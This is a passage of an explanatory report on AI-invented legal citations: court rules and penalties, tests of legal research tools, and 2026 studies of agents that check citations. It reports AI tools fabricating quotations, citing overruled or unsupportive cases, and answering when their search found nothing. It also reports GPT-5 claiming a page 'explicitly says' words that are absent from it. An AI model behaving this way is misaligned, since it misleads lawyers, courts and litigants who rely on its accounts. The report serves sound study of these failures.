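The wording clearly covers a checker's first two questions, whether the source exists and whether the name and reference match. It probably covers false quotations too. It is less clear whether a lawyer who cites a real case, with the right page number, for something the court never decided has cited it "accurately". A judge might treat that as a breach of the second promise instead, and then the signer's knowledge would matter again. The new wording doesn't mention whether the case is still good law.

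California and Texas have been considering similar rules, which *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, October 2026) describes as proposals. The State Bar of California's version would require lawyers to verify that their authorities exist and are accurate. The Texas version would require signers to vouch that a filing contains no fabricated citations, quotations or holdings, whoever made them up. It would cover an invented holding more clearly than Florida's wording does.

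### Do penalties deter?

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. His database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Demir reports that by October 2026 it contained 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

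Penalties have risen at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a New York judge said penalties usually ranged from $1,500 to $5,000. By December a lawyer in Oregon had been fined $15,500, and a law firm in Illinois and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that exposed their false citations.

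If penalties were going to stop the problem by themselves, the count should have started to fall by now. But it could also rise while lawyers were becoming more careful. The number of recorded matters is roughly a product:

filings × share prepared with AI × share of those with false citations × share that a court notices and writes about

If AI use doubles and courts become 50% more likely to notice a false citation, the number they notice triples even if the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations stays the same. If penalties cut that share by a third, the number still doubles. Nobody knows the real values. AI use has certainly grown, and opponents look harder for false citations now that judges may order reimbursement for the work. How often the tools invent citations also varies between versions, as Liu and colleagues' tests of ChatGPT showed.

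Charlotin's own searching also affects the total. Of the matters now listed, 1,264 date from 2026 and 939 from earlier years, but in late December 2025 the database had only 712 entries. Most of the difference must be older decisions that he added later. Incidents still seem to have become more frequent, because even if all 939 dated from 2025, the daily rate in 2026 would be at least 60% higher.

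The growth may have levelled off since then. In December 2025 Charlotin was adding five or six cases a day. An early copy of his database shows 979 entries by late January 2026, so the total rose by between four and five a day from then until October. The problem may have stopped accelerating, or one person may not be able to add cases any faster. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that the work was starting to feel like "a bit too much".

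Canadian figures have similar limits. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) counts seven decisions that flagged non-existent cases in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. These 111 decisions identify at least 211 non-existent cases, but 54 of the decisions do not specify which citations were false, so the true number is probably higher. Macintosh Zheng and Charlotin are each building a citation checker, which gives both a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check the decisions they list.

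Researchers could learn more by taking random samples of Florida filings from before and after 15 June 2026, checking every citation, and doing the same in a state that kept its old rule. The comparison would take a lot of work, but it would not depend on what judges happened to notice.

Some lawyers don't change even after a warning. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 and found five lawyers who appeared in more than one. One of them was called out by a court in four cases within 30 days. In another case, in California, a judge asked lawyers about two false citations in a brief. They removed those two but refiled the brief with other false citations still in it.

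A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The next month, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, according to the passage quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). The *Ayinde* barrister had raised the same possibility in her own case, in her second statement, and the High Court had told lawyers more than a year earlier to check such results.

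But enforcement did change behaviour at Haringey Law Centre. Before the case, its staff did not check the citations of the barristers they hired, because it had not occurred to them that a barrister would rely on non-existent cases. The solicitor in charge then told his colleagues to check every citation. Any law centres and firms that did the same after reading the judgment would not appear in a database of failures.

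A lawyer who thinks only about the cost will check a citation if c < p × q × S, where c is the cost of checking, p is the probability the lawyer gives to the citation being false, q is the chance of getting caught if it is, and S is the penalty. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to make lawyers take notice. Such a fine would raise S, but a lawyer who believes that p is zero would still have no reason to check. Publicity about the fine might do more good than the fine itself, because other lawyers would learn from it that p is not zero.

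People without lawyers are the least likely to know this. They account for 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions, or 78%. In the American data Pfefferkorn downloaded, 160 cases involved people representing themselves and 114 involved lawyers. Ontario requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic, but Macintosh Zheng points out that someone who doesn't know AI invents cases will sign in good faith.

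Judges also tend to be lenient with people who don't have lawyers. Such people were involved in 30 of the 50 most recent entries in the January 2026 copy of the database. Half of the 30 received a warning, and one of those also had arguments struck out. Seven received no recorded penalty, and only two had to pay money. One federal judge in Montana took a more practical approach and ordered the person to file a paper copy of every authority cited. Someone who has to find a case before citing it will discover that it doesn't exist, even if they have never heard of hallucination.

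### Who signs, who checks and who can punish

Enforcement in court has four parts, and each can fail separately.

The first is an identified signer. Ritchie held the barrister responsible because her name was on the document, and the law centre could not avoid responsibility by saying she had written it.

The second is an opponent with a motive to check. The council's solicitor searched for *El Gendi* because his client would otherwise have had to answer it. Fee awards strengthen the motive, and it is weaker when the other side has no lawyer. In *Al-Haroun*, the judge's assistant rather than the opponent compiled the list of false citations.

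The third part is a judge who must rule. The barrister and the law centre could answer the council's letters evasively, but once the council applied for costs, a judge had to decide the application. Relying on judges also puts much of the work on the courts. Bloomberg Government quotes a Texas judge who complained that her busy court had "scant resources" for finding false citations. Judges also make the same mistakes, and the chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee criticised two judges in 2025 for publishing faulty rulings.

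Finally, a lawyer who signs a filing has a licence to lose. A regulator can investigate long after the lawsuit has ended, and a lawyer who can afford a £2,000 order may not be able to withstand suspension.

The table compares people in court with the companies and users involved in an ordinary AI answer. A developer trains the model and a deployer builds it into a product, though one company may do both.

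| | Identified signer | Opponent with a motive to check | Judge who must rule | Licence to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer in a lawsuit | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Person without a lawyer | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| AI developer | Not for each answer | Rarely | Only if somebody sues | Usually not |
| AI deployer | Not for each answer | Rarely | Only if somebody sues | Only in a regulated profession |
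| User outside court | Only if they publish or submit the answer | Rarely | Rarely | Only if they are a professional |

The company behind a well-known chatbot is easy to identify, but it doesn't vouch for each citation as a lawyer does by signing a brief. Researchers and journalists test samples of the chatbot's answers, and rivals may publicise the failures, but none of them has a reason to check the answer that one particular user received. That user may have the strongest interest in the answer being right, but asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

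Pfefferkorn argues that companies selling AI research tools also have a duty not to exaggerate their reliability. This duty suits a developer better than responsibility for every sentence, because a regulator or court could compare an advertised error rate with a measured one. It would also help lawyers and other users estimate p correctly, although they would still not know which answers were wrong.

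A deployer can have all four parts by entering a profession that already has them. The Civil Justice Council describes Garfield Law, an English firm whose AI platform drafts simple court documents. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates the firm, required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for professional standards. A human lawyer oversees all the documents. If one of them contains an invented case, an opponent can look it up, a judge can act on it, and the regulator knows which solicitors to ask.

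## Legal research tools that retrieve before they answer

Lawyers have to answer for every citation, so they have good reason to prefer a chatbot that looks cases up. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both launched one in the autumn of 2023, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database of real law before they write. This prevents most invented cases. But when researchers at Stanford and Yale tested three of the tools in 2024, the tools answered between 17% and 33% of the questions with a false statement or a citation to a source that did not support the answer.

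### From a question to a cited answer

The vendors publish few technical details, but the tools work in roughly the same steps, and each step can go wrong.

A tool can only find what is in its collection. Lexis+ AI draws on LexisNexis's whole library of cases, statutes, regulations and commentary. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research covers a similar range, along with Westlaw's headnotes and KeyCite signals. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only about 90,000 guides, checklists and similar resources written by the company's lawyers, so it often finds nothing to base an answer on. A tool that searches a full library may instead retrieve an overruled decision, because the library keeps overruled decisions alongside good ones for lawyers, who need both.

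The search usually compares meanings as well as keywords. Software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the passage's embedding d, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The formula doesn't account for which court decided a case or whether the case is still good law, so developers have to build that in separately.

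In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) give an example of how relying on similarity alone can retrieve the wrong case. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by a different judge. The order uses the word "judge" nine times in only about 900 words, and its plaintiff is named William Luther.

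A good search may also require some legal analysis before it starts. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

The tool then ranks the passages and gives the highest-ranked ones to the language model. A passage taken out of a document can lose the context that shows what it is about. When asked about a deadline under the bankruptcy rules, Lexis+ AI based its answer on a case about deadlines in the tax court. The researchers could see which documents the tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received, so they couldn't tell whether the passage had left out the crucial information or the model had failed to use it.

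If the search misses the right case, the model should report that it found nothing suitable, but it often answers anyway. Demir tested this in October 2026 with multiple-choice questions about which holding a court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as an option. Six generative language models picked a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. These were general models choosing from a list, so the rate in a research product could be quite different, but the product's model can make the same mistake whenever a search fails.

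The model can misread a passage even when the tool retrieves the right one. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court said that the company behind the online game Second Life had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool reported that the court itself had recognised it.

Finally, the tool links its citations to the documents and shows the citator signals that the publisher's editors prepared. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool adds citations after it has written the text and leaves out cases with a red flag. One of its answers stated an exception to a rule without a citation, using wording from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. If the researchers are right about the cause, the tool repeated the overruled law but left out the flagged citation that would have been the reader's best clue to the error.

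### Two hundred and two questions

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before putting them to the tools, apart from one they had already tried. Preregistration matters because anyone who tries enough questions on a chatbot can find some that make it look bad.

Eighty of the questions were about general legal research, including some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because federal appeals courts disagreed or a court had overturned the leading case. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. In one of those 22, the user wanted a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on somebody's solar panels.

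The researchers graded each answer by hand on whether it was correct and, if so, whether its sources supported it. Their example is the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal to answer. "No" is a hallucination, and so is "yes" citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, because the source doesn't support the answer. A citation to overruled law or to the wrong jurisdiction also counts as a hallucination. A fourth person, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and disagreed on seven.

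| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered the same questions without a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. So retrieval reduced hallucinations, but much less than the advertising suggested.

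Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most questions, and those can't count as hallucinations. When incomplete answers are excluded, its rate rises to about 46%, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's long answers also put it at a disadvantage, because one false statement is enough to fail an answer. If errors were independent and equally likely in every word, a tool with Lexis+ AI's per-word error rate would fail about 31% of the time, instead of 21%, when writing 350-word answers. On that rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap between the two tools. This hardly matters to the lawyer, since longer answers also take longer to check.

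The researchers also looked for the causes of each hallucination, which could have more than one. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant passage, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Given each tool's overall hallucination rate, these errors affected about 20% of all the questions put to Westlaw's tool and 5% of those put to Lexis+ AI. Poor searches contributed to hallucinations on about 7% of questions for Westlaw and 8% for Lexis+ AI. Most of the difference in the tools' hallucination rates therefore came from how the model used the documents after finding them.

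### A rule that its own source had abolished

Someone asked Lexis+ AI about police searches of cars. It answered that if a driver can't produce identification, officers may search the places in the car where a wallet might be. It said that the court in *Arturo D.* had upheld such a search, and it cited *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real. But *Lopez* is the decision in which the California Supreme Court overruled *Arturo D.*

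A citator signal would not have helped much here, because the signal beside *Lopez* covers only *Lopez*, the case that changed the law. To catch the error, a checker has to notice that the rule in the sentence comes from a different case than the one in the link. The same thing happened in an unscored trial question. Lexis+ AI stated an abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and linked to a later case that had described that standard and carried a positive Shepard's signal.

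Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake about abortion law, and its error is harder to excuse because the three Thomson Reuters articles it cited all discuss the overruling. One of them has "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

In another answer, Westlaw's tool reversed a holding. In *Robers v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how much a fraudulent borrower owes after the lender has taken the property that secured the loan. The law gives credit for any part of the lost property that the victim gets back. The tool's answer cited *Robers* as establishing that the collateral counts as a return of part of the loan money. The Court had held that the law's wording refers to the money the banks lost "and not to the collateral". The case exists, its name and number match, and it deals with the right subject, so only a reader who opened it would find the mistake.

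### The vendors object

The first version of the study, from May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson, quoted in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, but granted it after the study came out. AI-Assisted Research gave accurate answers twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI and also hallucinated twice as often.

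LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) raised another fair complaint. The first version of the study quoted Mike Dahn, a Thomson Reuters executive, as saying that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", but did not mention that he was talking about the product the researchers had not tested. The published article names the product, which the researchers had tested by then.

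Dahn responded to the new results by saying that internal testing had found AI-Assisted Research about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). This could be true even though the Stanford figure was 42%, because the researchers deliberately chose hard questions and did not claim to measure the error rate in everyday use. For example, if the tool answers 42% of hard questions and 95% of routine ones accurately, it will be 90% accurate overall when about one question in eleven is hard. Nobody outside the company can test this explanation, because only the vendors know what lawyers ask. The lower figure is more relevant to a lawyer with a hard question.

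LexisNexis used the study in its marketing, with a headline that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as its rival's product. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three*, the company also narrowed its own claim, explaining that it did not promise perfection, only that all the linked citations were free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could keep this promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. The promise means only that the source exists, not that it supports the answer. Even this narrow promise may not always have held, since they also mention a 2024 social media post reporting that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

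LexisNexis also said that its own research had found a lower rate and that the researchers had not contacted it beforehand, according to Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360 Pulse. In a statement reproduced by infoDOCKET, Thomson Reuters said it wanted researchers to agree on benchmarks and definitions with people in the industry. The researchers are wary of this, pointing out that vendor-led audits missed serious problems in facial recognition and hiring software, and they would prefer an independent body to run the tests. Agreed definitions, at least, do seem necessary, since LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters defined "hallucination" differently, and Thomson Reuters executives had defined it in two different ways.

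### Tests of newer tools

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the 2024 study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

For *VLAIR*, an evaluation of legal research published in October 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT with web search and to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

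The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The Stanford study lacked a human comparison, and a 17% failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often people fail. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the lawyers, who wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context or on weighing several sources.

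The specialist products and ChatGPT were equally accurate, at 80%, but the specialist products scored six points higher on average for their sources. ChatGPT scored higher on sources only for questions that needed the latest information. A curated collection therefore seems to have improved the citations without making the answers more accurate. However, the questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search, which removed one of the harder parts of the task. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by 14 points on average.

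These percentages can't be turned into hallucination rates. Vals gave 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation. An answer that states the law correctly and clearly but cites a case that doesn't support it could score 60%, whereas the Stanford study would count it as a hallucination. An average of 78% could mean that 78 answers in 100 were perfect and the other 22 scored zero, or that all 100 were correct and well presented but earned less than half the marks for their sources. A lawyer checking citations would have very different amounts of work in these two situations.

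The results also include none of the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Companies are more likely to withdraw after a bad result, so the published scores probably make legal AI look better than it is. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

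### Real cases and invented quotations in *Farris*

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved CoCounsel, one of the newer products. Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes and was appealing an increase in his sentencing level for leading others. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then spent six hours working on the draft. The judges first became suspicious because the file he submitted was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

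Every authority in question was real, but three quotations attributed to them were fake. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, both of which the brief also misstated. It claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed an increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, when that defendant had conceded that he did.

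The lawyer admitted that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked them properly. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The judges denied him payment for the appeal, replaced him, ordered new briefs and sent their opinion to the disciplinary authorities. They held that citing real cases did not excuse him. They also warned, citing Magesh and colleagues, that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher.

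One case can't show how often CoCounsel makes such mistakes. The lawyer's own account is also the main evidence of how they got into the brief, and he had an obvious reason to blame the software. But the Stanford study would lead us to expect mistakes like these, with the right kind of case but the wrong content. Demir mentions a later, similar case, in which a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

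### What a curated collection removes

The main benefit of a curated collection is that the tool has real cases to cite. Magesh and colleagues print 20 hallucinations from the three products, and none is an invented case. The closest is a paragraph that Westlaw's tool invented and attributed to a real bankruptcy rule. The examples aren't a random sample, but they look very different from the ones in *Mata*, which included invented cases.

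The table goes back to the six questions for a checker and sets what these tools provide against the errors that got through.

| Question | What the tool provides | An error that got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the source exist? | Links to documents in the collection | The invented paragraph of a bankruptcy rule |
| 2. Do the name and reference match? | Both, from the database record | None among the 20 printed examples |
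| 3. Is the quotation there? | The full text, one click away | The three quotations in *Farris* |
| 4. Does it support the point? | The document, for a person to read | *Robers*, cited for the opposite of its holding |
| 5. Is it still good law? | A signal for the linked case | *Arturo D.*, cited through the case that overruled it |
| 6. Does it bind this court? | The name of the court | An appeals court ruling treated as one view among several |

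Lexis+ AI wrongly described a point of employment law as unsettled in the Eleventh Circuit. It treated older rulings by lower courts as conflicting with the court's own recent decision. Westlaw's tool made a more extreme error, reporting that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do.

The remaining errors are fewer, but each takes longer to find. Anyone can discover in a minute that *Varghese* isn't in the Federal Reporter. A lawyer has to read *Robers* to discover that it held the opposite, and has less reason to do so when the link works and the signal beside it is green. Magesh and colleagues conclude that lawyers must either check every statement by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool saved, or rely on answers whose error rate they don't know. They still think the tools are valuable for starting research,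 because a search by meaning can find cases that keywords miss.

Vendors could make checking easier by building tools that show the exact passage behind each sentence, so that the lawyer doesn't have to search a long opinion for it. If the passage comes from an overruled case, the tool should display the case with its red flag so that the lawyer can see where the sentence came from.

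## Software that checks the citations in a brief

Three studies from 2026 tested how well language models check legal citations. The best checkers caught almost every citation to a nonexistent case, but they missed many that gave the wrong page of the right case and flagged many sound citations as errors.

### How often models still invent citations

The amount of checking depends partly on how often the drafting models invent things. In the ChatGPT tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the rate of invention fell to 1.23% and then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Each of the eight models was at one time the default for free users, so people without lawyers probably relied on it.

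The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. The median case cited by the GPT-3.5 models had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one of the GPT-4o models. An obscure case takes longer to check and is more likely to be missing from a free database, so checking can take more work even as the error rate falls.

GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the best current models invent far fewer citations, at least when they cite statutes. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had 33 models answer 500 questions of Thai law from memory and looked up every section the models cited. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. The worst model, a small one that anyone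 can download, invented 53%.

These rates may not hold for American cases. Statute sections are numbered in order, so a guessed section number will often exist, whereas a case's volume and page numbers are arbitrary.

Invented sources are also only a small part of the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations by 15 models. It found that 1.6% were to provisions that did not exist and 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim. A checker that tested only for existence would have missed about 97% of these faulty citations. Software did the grading, though its verdicts on faulty citations matched those of a three-person legal team in 91% of the cases compared.

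### Errors planted in real briefs

Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 short texts to find out what a checker can catch. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 texts were language models' statements of what a real case had held, and only 42 of those were right when the researchers checked them against Westlaw.

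They then ran several models on 390 of the texts. For two of these models, the table shows recall, the share of the real errors each one caught.

| Error | How the researchers made it | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | Replaced the reference with one to a made-up series of reports | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | 100% | 100% |
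| Wrong pinpoint | Changed the page to another one in the same case | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented authority | Altered the holding, or used a model's own wrong statement of it | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The perfect score for non-existent cases slightly overstates how well the software detects them. One of the planted citations was "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", which a checker could reject without looking anything up, because no American reporter has that name. ChatGPT's *Varghese* citation used a real one, the Federal Reporter. The planted misquotations, though, are probably harder to catch than most of those in court papers, because they change only a word or two. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had attributed whole invented sentences to real cases.

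### Looking up, reading and changing the verdict

The checker in these tests was an agent, a program in which a language model chooses an action and uses the result to choose the next one. It could look up a citation on CourtListener, the free collection of American court opinions, or search there by keyword. It could also search the web, download an opinion, and search or read its text.

The agent kept a written list of every citation, quotation and legal proposition in the excerpt, and marked each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. It updated the list after every action and had to finish within 30 steps.

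One excerpt cited "Mohawk, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for two quoted phrases. The agent, running GPT-5, first looked up page 608 and found no case there, because the database lists cases by their first page. It then tried page 599, which led it to *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, and found both phrases in the downloaded opinion. It marked the quotations correct but left the pinpoint pending because the downloaded text had no page numbers. A later web search turned up a document that placed one phrase on page 608 and the other on page 605, outside the cited range, but the agent did not flag the pinpoint.

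A program that treated the first failed lookup as proof that the case didn't exist would have wrongly reported that the lawyer invented a Supreme Court case. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which is one reason they did so badly on pinpoint citations. The page numbers are often available only in the commercial databases.

GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors with the lookups, up from 58.2% without them. However, only 40.8% of its flags were real errors.

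Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, with the Claude Opus 4.8 model. It caught 62.8% of the errors (its recall, R), fewer than GPT-5, but 76.1% of its flags were right (its precision, P). On the F1 score, the usual way to combine the two figures, 2PR / (P + R), Claude Code scored 68.8% and GPT-5 scored 55.0%. A lawyer who could be fined over a single missed error might still choose GPT-5, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight.

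In more than a third of GPT-5's misses, the agent used up its 30 steps before checking the citation, so those misses had nothing to do with law. In about 40% of the excerpts, it wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup.

Checking a complete brief would be much more work. The longest one the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, while the test texts average between three and four. Checking it would take more than 4,000 steps at GPT-5's average of 15.3 steps per text, and the agent would have to keep its list accurate throughout.

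The agents also caught more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made without AI's help. One brief cited "Fuentes v. Shervin" instead of *Fuentes v. Shevin*, and gave volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports for a case in volume 567. Appellate lawyers and their opponents had presumably read these briefs closely. Software like this could be useful for proofreading even if nobody trusts it to judge legal questions.

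### When the database has no record of a real case

A checker that relies on an incomplete database will flag some real cases as fake. The test texts contained 132 valid citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 25.0%, and Claude Code about 11%.

Gaps like these are common. CourtListener failed to find about 10% of the citations in the original briefs, mostly ones with Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The database in the earlier worked example had a similar gap. It held 90% of real judgments, and only about 9% of the citations that a search could not find were fabricated.

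GPT-5 did better than Gemini because it checked other sources. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations this way and left another 33 undecided. For example, CourtListener had no match for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, so GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case by the same number.

This was good evidence because the document came from a lawsuit filed in 2014. The same kind of evidence would be weaker for a recent citation, since judges now quote invented citations to condemn them. A checker that accepted any mention in a court document would approve *Varghese*, which appears in Castel's order. The checker needs to analyze the surrounding text, or at least give more weight to documents from before 2022.

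Claude Code often searched for the opinion's content instead of its number. That can find a case that CourtListener holds without its Westlaw number, but it doesn't confirm that the number is right.

Liu and colleagues treat poor access to legal data as a major limit on these checkers and say it accounts for a substantial share of the weaker models' false alarms. Their own figures suggest a fairly small share. GPT-5's recall and precision imply about 385 false flags. Even if all 33 of the missing citations it flagged were separate flags, they would make up less than a tenth of the total. The share would be about the same for Gemini. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms, perhaps 60, so the 14 missing citations it flagged would be nearly a quarter. A complete free register like Canada's CanLII would help, especially with pinpoints and for people who can't afford Westlaw, but most of GPT-5's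 false alarms must have had other causes.

A checker can avoid many false accusations by having a third verdict besides "real" and "fabricated." *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of how training affects invented references, records a legal citation as "unverifiable" if CourtListener can't match it. This is more honest than calling the citation fabricated, but someone else still has to check it. The study classified 35.4% of its legal and academic citations combined as unverifiable.

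### The right topic on the wrong page

Many citation errors have causes other than gaps in a database. Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, gave models the cited text so they didn't have to search for it, and asked only whether it supported the sentence that cited it. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs, and compared 14 models or settings.

Verma then corrupted some of the citations in three ways. The easiest to detect replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. A harder one replaced it with another case cited nearby in the same opinion. The hardest changed only the pinpoint page, so the model saw a different page of the same judgment.

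The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the cases cited nearby, which Verma could test only in court opinions. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

GPT-5's mistake with *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* is typical. A court had quoted page 364 of that decision for the rule that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation, and its explanation was that the case "explicitly says" courts must consider a statement in its context, but those words are not on page 371.

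The model had treated a shared topic as support. Page 371 comes from the same dispute over what investors had been told, so it shares much of the sentence's vocabulary. But two pages can discuss the same doctrine and establish different things about it, and a page can describe the facts without stating a rule. An unrelated case is easy to reject because its topic is also different.

When GPT-5 failed to flag a citation to the wrong page, roughly two-thirds of the time it claimed that the page stated something that wasn't there. This may be worse than giving no reason, because a lawyer who reads that the page "expressly states" the rule will probably not open it.

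Part of this problem doesn't need a language model. When GPT-5 wrongly approved a citation with a quotation attached, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught these errors. It would have to allow for line breaks and for the accepted ways lawyers alter quotations, such as brackets and omissions, but programs can handle most of these. The software could then use the language model mainly for paraphrases, which a text search can't check.

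Citing the wrong page of the right case is also a fairly mild error, since the reader may find the passage a few pages away. Citing a case for the opposite of its holding, as with *Robers*, misleads anyone who trusts the citation. Verma's results matter mainly because they suggest that models don't check support as carefully as their explanations imply.

The labels are imperfect too. In small samples, three legal analysts agreed with them about 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the changed pages may still support the sentence, and some of the original citations may have been weak, so a perfect score was probably not possible.

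### A more encouraging test

In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) got much better results by giving models the whole opinion. They wrote 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions supported some claims, contradicted others, and didn't address the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted 97% of the claims correctly, and five of the other six models scored at least 90%.

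The task was easier because a model that has the whole opinion doesn't have to judge a single page. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because it had picked out the real examples on which the researchers modelled their claims. Still, 97% is good evidence that a model can check most statements about a case if it has the complete text.

The errors followed the same pattern as Verma's. Across the seven models, 4.3% of the contradicted claims passed as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. Missing support is harder to detect because the model has to check the whole opinion without filling the gap with something plausible, whereas a single conflicting passage is enough to reveal a contradiction.

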